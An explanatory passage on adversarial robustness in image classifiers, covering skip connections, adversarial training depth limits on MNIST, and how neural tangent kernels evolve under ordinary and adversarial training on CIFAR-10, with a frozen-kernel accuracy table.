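Experiments on MNIST agreed with this. In 20-layer networks without skip connections, adversarial training with a perturbation limit of 0.3 failed at a width of 256 but worked at 512. Ordinary training reached high accuracy at every depth and width tested. The theory assumes very wide networks and describes only the early stages of training. It also doesn't rule out every design without skip connections, since Liu, Salzmann and colleagues successfully trained a VGG, which has none.

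Skip connections can therefore help both attackers and defenders. Removing them made the DARTS network harder to attack after ordinary training, but it could also make a deep network impossible to train adversarially, and adversarial training is a much stronger defence. Pang and colleagues did not report adversarial training for the altered cells, so it is not known whether those cells would still be harder to attack after it.

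### How the kernel changes during training

Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, tracked the kernels of ResNet-18s on the CIFAR datasets. Under both kinds of training the kernel changed rapidly and came close to its final form within about 30 epochs, but adversarial training led to a different kernel. They compared the spread of the eigenvalues using the effective rank

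$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

which is 1 if a single eigenvalue dominates and equals the number of images if all the eigenvalues are the same. The kernel had a higher effective rank after adversarial training. That suggests more even learning speeds, but it doesn't determine the condition number. A kernel for 500 images with 499 equal eigenvalues and one close to zero has an effective rank of about 499 and an enormous $\kappa$.

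Loo and colleagues froze the kernel at different stages and trained a new linear model on top to find out how much robustness comes from the kernel itself. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10, with PGD limited to 4/255.

| Frozen kernel | Clean, ordinary second stage | PGD, ordinary second stage | Clean, adversarial second stage | PGD, adversarial second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.1 | 0.0 | 10.5 | 6.3 |
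| After ordinary training | 85.1 | 41.4 | 84.9 | 76.2 |
| After adversarial training | 79.7 | 55.5 | 81.2 | 57.5 |

The kernel from before training did not produce a robust classifier, even with adversarial training in the second stage. Adversarial examples made with that kernel also failed to transfer to fully trained networks. This is further reason to doubt that a $\kappa$ computed before training can predict the trained network's weaknesses.

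The kernel from adversarial training gave a model considerable robustness even when the second stage used only ordinary images. The kernel from ordinary training did too, although the ordinary network itself had almost no robust accuracy. Loo and colleagues suggest that the network's fragility comes largely from what it learned early, while its kernel was still changing. They also warn that PGD is unproven as an attack on models trained with a frozen kernel. The 76 per cent figure especially needs confirmation with stronger attacks, because it is far above the 52 per cent that standard adversarial training achieved.
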